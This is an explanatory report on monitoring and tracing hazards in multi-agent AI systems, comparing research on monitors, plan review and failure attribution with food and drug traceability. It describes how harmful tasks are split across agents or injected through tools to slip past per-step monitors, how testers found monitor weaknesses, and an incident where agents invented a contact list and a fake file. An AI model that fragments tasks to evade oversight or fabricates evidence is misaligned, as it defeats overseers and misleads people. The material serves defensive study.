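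Keeping more records does not necessarily help a monitor distinguish hazardous sequences of steps from harmless ones. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that run in a loop, finding and completing one task after another without supervision. The usual safeguards start afresh with each task. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor sees over a whole run is equally probable in hazardous and harmless runs, the chance of an alarm is the same in both. To catch 90% of the hazardous runs, the monitor would have to raise an alarm in at least 90% of the harmless ones. Storing the same observations for longer doesn't change this, because the information that would distinguish the runs was never recorded.

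The condition in this proof is strict, and the curry example doesn't meet it if the monitor sees all four agents' records. The records look ordinary individually but not together, so the monitor could catch the hazard if it compared the right things.

Hu and Wang's experiments show how much that proviso matters. They tested a trained detector on harmful material that several agents had produced in pieces. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 when single pieces still contained suspicious evidence, and about 0.5 when they did not. Joining the pieces into one long text left it at about 0.5. A monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together into a single object scored 1.0. In the kitchen example, stapling the data sheet to the label would help only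 if someone compared the two lists of allergens.

High scores can also come from the wrong evidence. On another benchmark, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only record length scored 0.94. Its score fell to chance when they made harmful and harmless records equally long.

### Reviewing the plan before work starts

Dangerous combinations are best caught before anyone acts on them. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested reviewing plans at that stage. An orchestrator, the AI model that divides up the work, turned each of 14 office requests into a plan with three subtasks. One plan was to fetch customer records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service without the approval that company policy required. Two general-purpose safety filters checked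 the 42 subtasks one at a time and passed them all. An AI judge then read each complete plan alongside the company's policy, and fixed rules traced where the data would go.

The judge classified ten of the 14 plans as unsafe, and the rules flagged nine of those ten. Neither the judge nor the rules flagged any of eight harmless plans. Ahad and colleagues therefore report that the two together detected every confirmed case with no false alarms.

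That result is partly circular, because a case counted as confirmed only if the judge had called the plan unsafe, so the judge could not miss one. A separate AI grader had scored all 14 plans as violations, but the judge was uncertain about four of them. If the grader was right, the judge caught only 10 of the 14 (71%). The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because a judge that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time.

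Ahad and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their other claim, that better checks on single subtasks could not close the gap. When they asked an AI model to look for violations step by step, it found a problem within a single step in all 14 cases. In the study, reviewing the whole plan worked better than weak filters, but a good local check might have caught many of the same plans.

Reviewing the plan for the curry would not have revealed the danger. Buying the spice, storing it, cooking with it and labeling the result was a good plan, and the danger appeared only when the usual blend ran out. To catch it, a reviewer would also have needed current facts about the ingredients.

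*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that had such facts. Each reviewer compared a plan for a chemical synthesis with a laboratory's records of its materials, equipment and safety controls. The 102 cases came from 34 publications, with three versions for each publication that differed in a single record. The reviewer should approve the plan if the records supported it, ask a human if a necessary fact was missing, and reject the plan if a record contradicted it. For instance, a reviewer had to compare one plan with the records to see that the specified volume of a reagent would supply only 42% of the amount needed, because the batch on the shelf was too weak.

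Zhang and colleagues compared a single AI model that read everything at once with a committee of specialist models for areas such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment. They also tested their own system, ChemTriage, in which a cheaper model lists each requirement next to the record that supports it. A stronger model then reviews the case again unless the cheaper one found that an explicit requirement is not met. The percentages in the table cover only the reviews each system completed.

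| Reviewer | Sound plans approved | Plans with missing facts referred to a human | Contradicted plans rejected | Cost of 102 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16% | 85% | 79% | $21 |
| Committee | 52% | 14% | 76% | $187 |
| ChemTriage | 38% | 85% | 91% | $16 |

The single model asked for human help too often, and the committee asked too rarely. The single model asked about roughly four in five of the sound plans, almost as often as with the incomplete ones, so the laboratory could learn very little from its requests. The committee usually approved or rejected a plan even when a fact was missing.

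Some of the committee's errors came from the program that combined its findings. The program discarded any objection that was not linked to a particular record in the required way, and approved the plan if none remained. In one case, the model acting as arbiter recommended rejection, but the program approved the plan. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the case with each of the three possible recommendations, the program approved the plan every time. In a small trial of a version that kept the arbiter's objections, wrongful approvals fell from three in six to one in six, but needless delays rose from one in four to three in four.

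ChemTriage had the best overall accuracy, mainly because it delayed fewer sound plans than the single model did. It was no better at stopping bad ones. On the cases that both completed, ChemTriage wrongly approved 6 of 64 plans and the single model wrongly approved 4. Both got 19 cases wrong and gave the same wrong answer in 18 of them, probably because ChemTriage used the same model for its second review.

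The study used one family of AI models, each system reviewed each case once, and nobody carried out the plans. The cases may also have been easier than real laboratory records, since a simple program could guess the right answer in 92 of the 102 cases from the wording of the changed record alone.

### Watching the work as it happens

A monitor that runs during the work can use facts that were not available at the start, but it must raise the alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures both detection and timing. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user divides a harmful task into several requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, such as its email. The rest are harmless comparisons, including cases in which the agent refuses.

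Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent carried out the overall goal. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table gives results on divided tasks for Google's Gemma 4, one of the AI models they used as a monitor. They set each monitor's sensitivity separately for the two columns.

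| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of the requests, with the whole conversation so far in view | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation so far in view | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts that the model had first picked from the conversation so far | 93% | 50% |

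Seeing the conversation so far clearly improved detection. But the monitor that saw only one message at a time caught 78%, so most of these transcripts must have contained a message that looked suspicious by itself. The curry example contains no such message, so a monitor that did well on this benchmark might still miss it.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm can still prevent harm, and many of the early alarms that the researchers inspected were about preparations for harm. But it can also interrupt someone who would have gone no further. Buying a spice that contains mustard is a similar preparatory step, since it becomes dangerous only if the label stays wrong. With most AI models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful point.

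The timing figures depend heavily on how early an alarm can come and still count as well timed. Accepting alarms up to four messages earlier raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points. AI models wrote most of the transcripts and, in the divided tasks, marked where the harm began. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

When malicious instructions came through a tool, what the monitor judged mattered more than how much it saw. A monitor that saw the whole conversation and judged the intent of the requests had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. One that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.985.

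Sometimes the relevant evidence is spread over many user accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that a company providing AI agents could run across all its customers. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups requests with similar content across accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, another AI model reads its most suspicious requests together. Few requests reach that stage, so the system adds little delay to about 99% of the traffic.

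The researchers hid hacking campaigns in simulated traffic from coding and web agents. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, their monitor caught 81–87% of the campaigns and refused 2.4–3.1% of the harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. At 100 to 1, their monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

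The new monitor also detected misuse about 30% earlier. In the heavier traffic, it took 25 harmful steps to detect misuse in the slowest cases, down from 37. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real provider may well have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that it sometimes put related requests in different groups, which delayed the review, and that it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

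This method relies on the pieces being similar and at least slightly suspicious. A data sheet, a product code and a recipe record have little wording in common, and no sensible monitor would score any of them as suspicious. The study is good evidence that a provider can detect more cases of deliberate misuse by comparing accounts, but it gives little reason to expect the same method to find accidental hazards.

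Wu and colleagues, who proved the limit for AI loops, also built a monitor that keeps a record of earlier rejections, permissions and signs of attack from one task to the next. They tested it on 1,000 runs with five kinds of violation, most of which were visible only in records from outside the current task. The violations succeeded in 88.4–97.6% of runs with the comparison systems, but in only one run (0.1%) with the full monitor. In matching runs without a violation, the agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks.

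The improvement is so large partly because of how Wu and colleagues designed the test. They aimed each kind of violation at one part of their monitor, and removing that part brought the violation's success rate back to at least 96%. The experiment therefore shows that the parts work as intended, but provides little evidence about violations that nobody planned for. In another test, on tasks they had not used to tune the monitor, the ordinary safeguards already held the success rate to 6.2%, and the persistent record reduced it to zero.

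Wu and colleagues also examined how long such a record should last. In one version, a warning set a risk score to 0.8, and the monitor blocked sensitive tasks while the score was at least 0.5. The score then fell by 30% in each quiet round, to 0.56 and then 0.39. After two such rounds the monitor no longer blocked anything, and 97% of the violations succeeded. When the score stayed constant instead, the monitor blocked every violation.

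Because the monitor had no procedure for clearing warnings, an attacker could disrupt the agent's work just by triggering one. In runs where that was the attacker's only aim, the agent never completed all its legitimate work. In the kitchen, a permanent mustard alert would keep the curry off sale even after someone had printed the correct label. Wu and colleagues recommend adding a secure way to clear warnings. They also point out that if a monitor stops work and calls for a person, someone must be available to respond.

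*HARP* reports a similar trade-off in a simulated finance system with seven agents. Of the five defences it tested against attacks, checking the whole record for consistency left the least harm, but it used more resources or made the system less useful.

### Checking the result instead of the steps

A monitor may not need to see every step if it can see the result. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied this in a setting with no attacker in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games, managing the capacity of an online service, and compiling a daily report. Some programs had to include their own checks, which ran at every step. The researchers then changed the environment so that a program could fail at its task even though each of its actions was still valid.

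In four of the five areas, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. In the fifth, they caught all eight. A simpler rule raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. In the two arcade games and the online service, this rule missed 7–9% of the failures and seldom raised an alarm while a program was still working well. A broader monitor, which learned the normal range of many recorded quantities, missed 0–18% in those three areas, but it raised an alarm in more than half of the changed environments where the program still worked.

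Watching the result was much harder in the daily report task because the program could not observe whether its report was correct, and the broader monitor missed 61% of the failures. The most effective change was to tell Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back to fix a problem. Its new checks missed none of the failures in the report task, compared with 95% before, and the share missed in one of the games fell from 69% to 6%. Checks written by three other AI models still missed at least 84% after the same explanation. Local checks can therefore improve greatly when the model writing them is told their purpose and is capable enough to act on it.

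To check the result, the kitchen would have the finished curry tested in a laboratory. Tested portions can't be sold, so the company would have to test a sample. If a share p of the portions is defective and the laboratory tests n at random, the chance of finding at least one defective portion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of units defective | Chance that 60 tests find a defect | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
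|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

These figures assume that the test never misses a defect and that the defects are scattered at random. Sampling suits the curry better than these figures indicate, because the wrong spice goes into the whole batch, so one portion from each well-mixed batch would be enough. But if one batch in 1,000 had the wrong label, a company that tested only 60 batches would have only a 6% chance of finding one. The laboratory must also test for the right substance.

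### What do the false alarms cost?

Hazardous runs are common in a benchmark and usually rare in ordinary work. Suppose one run in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 90% of hazardous runs with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million runs, 100 are hazardous and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, which is less than 1%.

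Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of runs and the effort needed to check an alarm. A kitchen that makes 20 batches a day would make 10,000 in 500 working days, with about 100 false alarms, or one a week, and one dangerous batch. If comparing a data sheet with a label takes ten minutes, checking all the false alarms would take about 17 hours, which is little work for a 90% chance of preventing a severe allergic reaction.

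An AI provider with ten million runs a day would have about 100,000 false alarms a day at a 1% false-positive rate. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take roughly 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Using another AI model for the first review is cheaper, and could work well if its mistakes were independent of the monitor's. Two independent monitors, each with 90% detection and 1% false positives, would both flag 81% of the hazardous runs and only 0.01% of the harmless ones. About 45% of those shared alarms would be real. The identical errors in the ChemTriage study suggest that models from the same family may do much worse than this.

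The false-positive rates in the experiments are mostly too high for such heavy use. Pramod and colleagues allowed a rate of 10%. If one run in 10,000 were hazardous, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct, even with their best monitors. They chose the 10% limit to compare monitors and do not yet recommend using them on real traffic.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message also uses more computing power than one that reads each message once. For 70 messages of equal length, it reads about 35 times as much text. Pramod and colleagues find that the difference is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor does not have to run after every message.

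### Who can see the whole chain?

A monitor that has access to the whole chain also creates a privacy problem, because it collects information that separate agents may have kept apart for good reasons. In experiments by Patil and colleagues, agents protected a customer's health information better when they shared their query histories, but this also put everything the questioner had asked in one place. A whole-chain monitor for a hospital or bank would hold even more sensitive material, which a single break-in could expose.

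Brown and colleagues' monitor compares material from different customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors of this kind as surveillance of users. They warn that false alarms can interrupt people or send their conversations to human reviewers even when the agent was about to refuse the request. Longer memory makes this worse because a mistaken suspicion can affect how the monitor treats the same person's later work.

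A monitor can sometimes work with very little information. To catch the undeclared mustard, it only has to compare the allergens in the ingredients with those on the label, so it doesn't need the full recipe, the price of the spice or the names of customers. But a company can limit a monitor's data this way only if it already knows which comparison matters. A monitor restricted to the impurities that valsartan's makers expected would have had no information about NDMA. People who worry about unforeseen hazards therefore have a reason to collect everything, which conflicts with collecting as little as possible to protect privacy.

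Who runs the agents determines which monitors are possible. A company that runs every agent can combine all their logs chronologically. If an orchestrator divides up the work, Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring its record first, since it contains every subtask. That record may still lack facts that the agents discover later, such as the mustard in a substitute spice. The company also has to decide who may read the combined logs and who may stop the work.

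If the kitchen shares the work with a warehouse and a printing firm under agreed rules, one of the three could run a joint monitor, but that firm would learn the others' business secrets and gain the power to halt their work. An outside body could run it instead, though the firms would have to trust it with the same information. They could share less by sending only the two allergen lists to a shared service that compares them. This comes close to redesigning the handoff, which could prevent the mismatch instead of detecting it.

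In an open environment, a business can usually monitor only its own side of each exchange. An AI provider, unusually, can see the work of many unconnected customers. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate agent sessions. If the hackers had spread their work over several providers, each would have held only part of that evidence, and they could have combined it only by showing one another what their customers were doing.

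## Can the chain be traced afterwards, and does tracing prevent harm?

If no monitor catches a hazard in time, investigators have to work backwards from the harm. To make this possible, food and medicine laws require traceability, the ability to find out where a product came from and where it went. Tracing can stop an outbreak from growing, but it usually begins only after someone has been hurt. With AI agents, investigators may have a complete log and still disagree about which step caused the failure.

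### Two designs for tracing goods

Since 2005, the EU's General Food Law has required every food business to know its suppliers and the businesses it supplied. Investigators ask each firm in turn for the next link. This design is cheap and covers all food, but one firm with poor records can break the chain. The general rule also doesn't require a firm to record which incoming batch went into which product.

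The other design attaches an identifier to the goods and passes records along with them. Under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, most packages of prescription medicine carry a serial number, and each seller sends the buyer an electronic record of the packages sold. The FDA's food traceability rule uses lot codes in a similar way for higher-risk foods, such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and nut butters. A firm that turns ingredients into a new product gives it a new code and records the codes of any of these higher-risk foods it used.

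| Law | What firms record | Compliance dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Food Law | Immediate supplier and immediate business customer | In force since January 2005 |
| US drug supply chain law | Each package, at every sale | Legal deadline November 2023; the FDA's exemptions for firms still connecting their systems ran to May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and 27 November 2026 for small ones |
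| US food traceability rule | Lot codes, at packing, shipping, receiving and processing | Originally January 2026; Congress told the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028 |

In the curry kitchen, records kept under the EU rule would identify the spice supplier and the shops that bought the curry, but not which curries contained the substitute. The storage agent filed both blends under one product code, so a search by that code would return every curry made with either blend. The company would have to recall them all or work out the dates from delivery notes. If the supplier's batch number had stayed with the spice, the company could have recalled only the affected curries.

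The American laws also have gaps. The food rule doesn't list dried spices. Tracing under the drug law starts with the finished medicine, so its records would not cover the workshops that made crude heparin or the factory that made valsartan's active ingredient.

### How long tracing took in 2011

In May 2011, a strain of *E. coli* began to spread in northern Germany. It made more than 3,800 people in the country ill and killed more than 50. Hamburg asked the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, for help on 19 May. A week later, the city's authorities blamed Spanish cucumbers, but further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain.

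Investigators then asked groups of restaurant guests what they had eaten and compared the suppliers of the places where people had fallen ill. The trading records linked 41 clusters of illness to one sprout farm in Lower Saxony. On 10 June, 22 days after Hamburg's request, the federal authorities named sprouts as the cause.

Investigators later traced the outbreak past the farm to its seed supply. A second cluster appeared near Bordeaux in late June among people who had eaten sprouts grown from seeds sold by another company. A European task force compared the two supply chains and found a shared lot of fenugreek seeds from Egypt. The European Food Safety Authority announced this on 5 July, 47 days after Hamburg's request. Laboratories never found the strain in the seeds, so the conclusion depended on the trading records and the pattern of illness.

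New illnesses in Germany had peaked around 22 May, almost three weeks before the authorities named sprouts, so tracing came too late for most of the German patients. It mainly helped by finding other seeds from the same source, which the EU ordered off the market in July. In 2013, the EU began requiring batch-level records for sprouts and the seeds used to grow them, which moved this part of its food law closer to the second design.

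Better records can make individual searches much faster. In one trial, Walmart took almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mango to its farm with its existing records, and 2.2 seconds with a shared digital record. But Walmart already knew which packet to trace. In Germany, much of the delay came from working out which food to investigate, and a faster database would also have sped up the tracing of cucumbers, which were wrongly suspected.

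### Tracing needs a known hazard

People are exposed for as long as it takes to recognise the hazard and then find the affected goods. Tracing shortens only the search. Valsartan recalls began about a month after a customer complained of an unknown peak, but that complaint came more than six years after the new manufacturing process was approved. If recognition takes six years and tracing takes a month, even instant tracing removes only a little over 1% of the exposure time.

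A database can list every tablet that contains one factory's ingredient, but someone first has to suspect the ingredient. Similarly, before the customer reacted to the curry, a perfect record of the spice's path would have shown a purchase, a delivery, a recipe and a label, all in order. The company could have found the hazard in that record by comparing the data sheet with the label, but traceability laws don't require companies to check the record's contents this way.

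Part of the drug law can prevent harm. A pharmacy that suspects a package is fake can ask the manufacturer whether it issued the serial number. This protects patients against some counterfeits, but it would not have protected them against contaminated valsartan, because those packages were genuine.

Traceability may also prevent harm indirectly, since a firm that expects investigators to trace harm back to it has a reason to be careful. That incentive is strongest for hazards the firm could have known about and does little to prevent harm from combinations nobody has thought of.

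### Naming the agent and the step

For AI agents, the equivalent of tracing an outbreak is failure attribution, in which a person or an AI model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. The standard starting point is the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents. Of the runs, 58 came from a hand-built system and 126 from systems assembled by a program. The agents were doing general assistant tasks, such as searching the web for an answer, and human experts labelled the failures.

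The task in the benchmark is to find the decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step been replaced with a correct action, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. If several errors meet this test, the earliest counts as the answer.

In the 2025 study, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time. Methods published in 2026 did considerably better. The table gives their accuracy on the two parts of the benchmark.

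| Method | Hand-built system: agent / step | Program-assembled systems: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, February 2026 | 78% / 29% | 77% / 52% |
| BLADE, October 2026 | 59% / 31% | 67% / 54% |

The CHIEF figures come from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), and the BLADE figures come from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026). Small differences between the rows mean little because the experiments were separate and, on the hand-built system, a single run is worth two percentage points. Both methods identify the wrong step in about seven of ten runs of that system.

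BLADE is relevant to composition hazards because it examines handoffs. An AI model estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully and within the task's requirements. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A map of who passed what to whom would include both steps, but it would not show that the next agent had introduced the error.

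Guo and colleagues measured how much this distinction helps. Adding only the map of dependencies raised the share of correctly named steps on three sets of runs and slightly lowered it on a fourth. Adding the checks on how agents used the information raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that AI logs, like shipping records, contain the route but little information about what went wrong along it.

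### Are the newer scores as good as they look?

Some of the highest scores come from *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* inserts an error at one step of a successful run and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail because of the inserted error. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but this method also guarantees that there is one faulty step to find.

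BLADE identified the right step in 81% of the runs in this benchmark that used Magentic-One, a team of AI agents. For naturally occurring failures of the same system in Who&When, it identified the right step in 31%. Other differences between the runs, such as their length, may explain part of the gap.

Inserted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the cause of the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it one step at a time. For the two systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agents' reasoning, it picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier was right on 66% of inserted failures but only 20% of natural ones. BLADE's tests used other agent systems, so its scores may not depend on the same clues. But a method trained to spot oddly worded steps would probably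 find nothing in the curry kitchen, where every step looks normal.

Human experts often disagree about the cause as well. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have done. For example, an engineer who expected a web search might fault an agent for starting with code, while another would accept either approach.

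In and colleagues conclude that AI models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks implied, because those benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. The models' rankings of suspect steps matched the engineers' rankings much better than chance. But on the hand-built systems, the best single model scored about 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing gets 0.13. Disagreement among experts therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

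Replaying the run removes the need for an expert's label. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an AI model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the simulated online shop to its state just before that step, substitutes the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times and subtracts that success rate from the first, because the agent might have recovered anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

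These tests involved one agent at a time, so they provide no direct evidence about teams. They do show that explaining a failure and preventing one are different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards, when it knew the run had failed. When it supervised runs live, without that knowledge, it was the weakest of the five models tested and scored 14.5 points lower than it had on the same runs afterwards.

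### Why the curry has no single decisive error

The definition of a decisive error fails in the kitchen case. Rejecting the substitute, giving it a new code, reading the packaging and writing the label from the data sheet would each have prevented the harm, so all four steps pass the test. The rule that the earliest error counts would then blame the sourcing agent only because it acted first, even though it bought an approved product with a correct data sheet. The definition also assumes that the step was an error, but each of the four met its own requirements.

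Replay has the same difficulty. An AI model that proposed any one of these changes would score full marks, because the test measures whether a repair works. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not be at the original cause. For a composition hazard, knowing which repairs work is arguably more useful than a verdict on the cause, as long as the investigators ask for every repair that works, not just the first. A list of four possible changes lets the company compare their drawbacks. Rejecting every substitute with a new allergen would often leave the kitchen short of spice, while a new product code costs almost nothing.

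Some benchmarks already allow for more than one faulty component or agent, though they still assume that at least one was at fault. *POIROT* (2026) includes test settings in which the fault can lie in several components, and a prediction counts as correct only if it names exactly those components. On Aegis, a similar benchmark, Xu and Gao found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

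Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may fail to find a responsible agent. The log may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or the harm may have come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. They call the third case diffuse causation, and argue that investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together. Better records can help with the first two problems. The curry is a small example of the third, because even a perfect log would show no decisive step.

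### What to record at each handoff

Good records are still worth having, because investigators can't test the four repairs without knowing what each agent received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete logs and an environment where the run can be repeated both improve attribution. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate results, state changes and relevant context. They also suggest writing a readable summary for human reviewers at every handoff, with the sender, receiver, task and objective.

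In the kitchen, the log of the storage step should include the supplier's batch number, the data sheet that arrived with the delivery, and the rule that told the agent to reuse the old code, as well as "spice received, code assigned". An investigator could then see that the allergen information reached storage but not preparation. For the label, the log should identify which version of the recipe record the agent copied, since the company may have corrected the record before anyone investigates.

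Records should also show where information came from. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, which later agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A note of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished the file from a real list.

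Each log entry has to identify which running copy of an agent acted. "The storage agent" is not enough if the company runs six copies and changed the instructions of two of them last week. The identity should also lead to a person or team with authority over the agent, whom Reid and colleagues call its principal. That link can fail if several people's agents share one account, or if one agent works for several people and the log doesn't record who gave each task. The technology to prevent this already exists, so within a single company the remaining work is mostly setting up the accounts properly.

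### When the agents belong to different organisations

If the warehouse and the label printer are separate firms, they may keep excellent logs that nobody can match to each other. The warehouse might record that it sent "item 4471" to the kitchen, while the printer has only an order number. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement between the firms include a shared system of agent identities that any of them can check, a common log that reveals later alterations, and a cryptographic signature from each firm on its own part of the record.

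A signature proves that a firm vouched for an entry, not that the entry is true. In the Panamanian syrup case, signed records could have shown later buyers that the whole chain relied on one factory's claim, because traders could not have removed the factory's name unnoticed. But the factory could still have signed a false certificate.

Food tracing depends on every business having a name and an address that an inspector can visit, but an AI agent in an open environment such as the internet may have neither, and can return under a new identity after causing harm. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but they have little reason to do so for agents that people run on their own computers.

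The technical standards for such identities are mature, but Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues them. They compare this to the problem of securing websites, where a free, automated service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. AI agents have no equivalent. Withdrawing an identity is also hard without a central body that can notify everyone who relies on it. Short expiry times are the usual solution, but they suit brief tasks better than agents that run for months.

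## Can handoffs be designed so that hazards do not slip between steps?

Besides adding monitors and logs, a company can redesign the handoffs themselves. In the curry kitchen, giving the substitute spice a new product code would have been enough. Finding such a change before a customer falls ill is difficult, but engineers, food companies and computer scientists have developed several methods for doing so. Any of these methods could have dealt with the mustard, but they offer much less protection against a danger nobody is looking for, like the NDMA in valsartan.

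### Analysing the whole before dividing the work

STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson helped develop, starts with the harm and works back to the individual steps. Leveson and Thomas recommend using it early, while the design is still easy to change.

Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the kitchen, the loss is an injured customer, and the hazard is a curry that leaves the line with an allergen missing from its label. A hazard must describe the whole system, not a component or a cause. "The storage agent files the spice wrongly" would not qualify, because blaming one step this early makes it easy to overlook the others. Analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, that every label must list all the allergens in the curry. They can do this before considering mustard or substitutes.

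Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. They work out what information each agent needs to act safely and where it comes from. The labelling agent needs information about what is in the pot, but its only source is the recipe record. No arrow in the diagram runs to it from the pot, the spice or the data sheet. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram sometimes makes such gaps obvious, and here it probably would.

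The analysts then go through each agent's actions and look for unsafe control actions. There are four kinds, shown here for printing a label.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Not acting | A batch leaves without a label |
| Acting in the wrong circumstances | The agent prints the old ingredient list when the pot contains an allergen missing from it |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent prints the label before the cook chooses a spice, and the cook then uses a substitute |
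| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The agent keeps printing one label after the kitchen has moved on to another batch |

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action hazardous, since printing the old allergen list is safe on most days. The analysts turn each entry into a rule for the agent, such as never printing a list that omits an allergen in the pot.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could still happen. Equipment might break, or the agent's instructions might be wrong. The agent might also misjudge the situation because information was incorrect, late, misread or never available. Incorrect information most likely caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Its legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.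 Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them.

In the kitchen, the labelling agent would assume that the recipe record described what was in the pot. The record would be out of date because the product code hadn't changed, and the storage rule would be the reason it hadn't. An analyst who keeps asking why can therefore find the storage rule without waiting for an accident. Scenarios also cover correct decisions that are carried out badly, such as when a printer uses an old file.

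Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. They are describing their own method, though, and give no figures. They also say that the four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but a complete list of kinds doesn't tell analysts which circumstances make an action unsafe. The possible circumstances are endless, and analysts can still miss the one that matters. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presented a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers could spot gaps.

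### Critical control points in food

Food companies use a method that came out of the American space programme. NASA's food team at first tested finished products thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities, according to the agency's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Testing food usually uses it up, so a team that wanted near certainty would have had little left to send into space. For the Apollo missions, Paul Lachance at NASA and Howard Bauman at the food company Pillsbury focused on the production process instead. NASA says they identified the points where hazards could enter, worked out how to prevent them, and took frequent measurements at those points.

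The result is known as HACCP, short for hazard analysis and critical control points. A critical control point is a step where control is essential for dealing with a significant hazard. The FDA lists seven principles, which the kitchen could apply as follows:

1. Analyse the hazards. Spice blends may contain allergens.
2. Choose the critical control points. One is the moment when storage gives a delivery its code.
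3. Set a critical limit, which separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. The allergens on the data sheet must be the same as those on file for the code.
4. Monitor the point. The storage agent compares the two lists for every delivery.
5. Decide on corrective action. If the lists differ, the spice gets a new code, and nobody uses it until the recipe and label are up to date.
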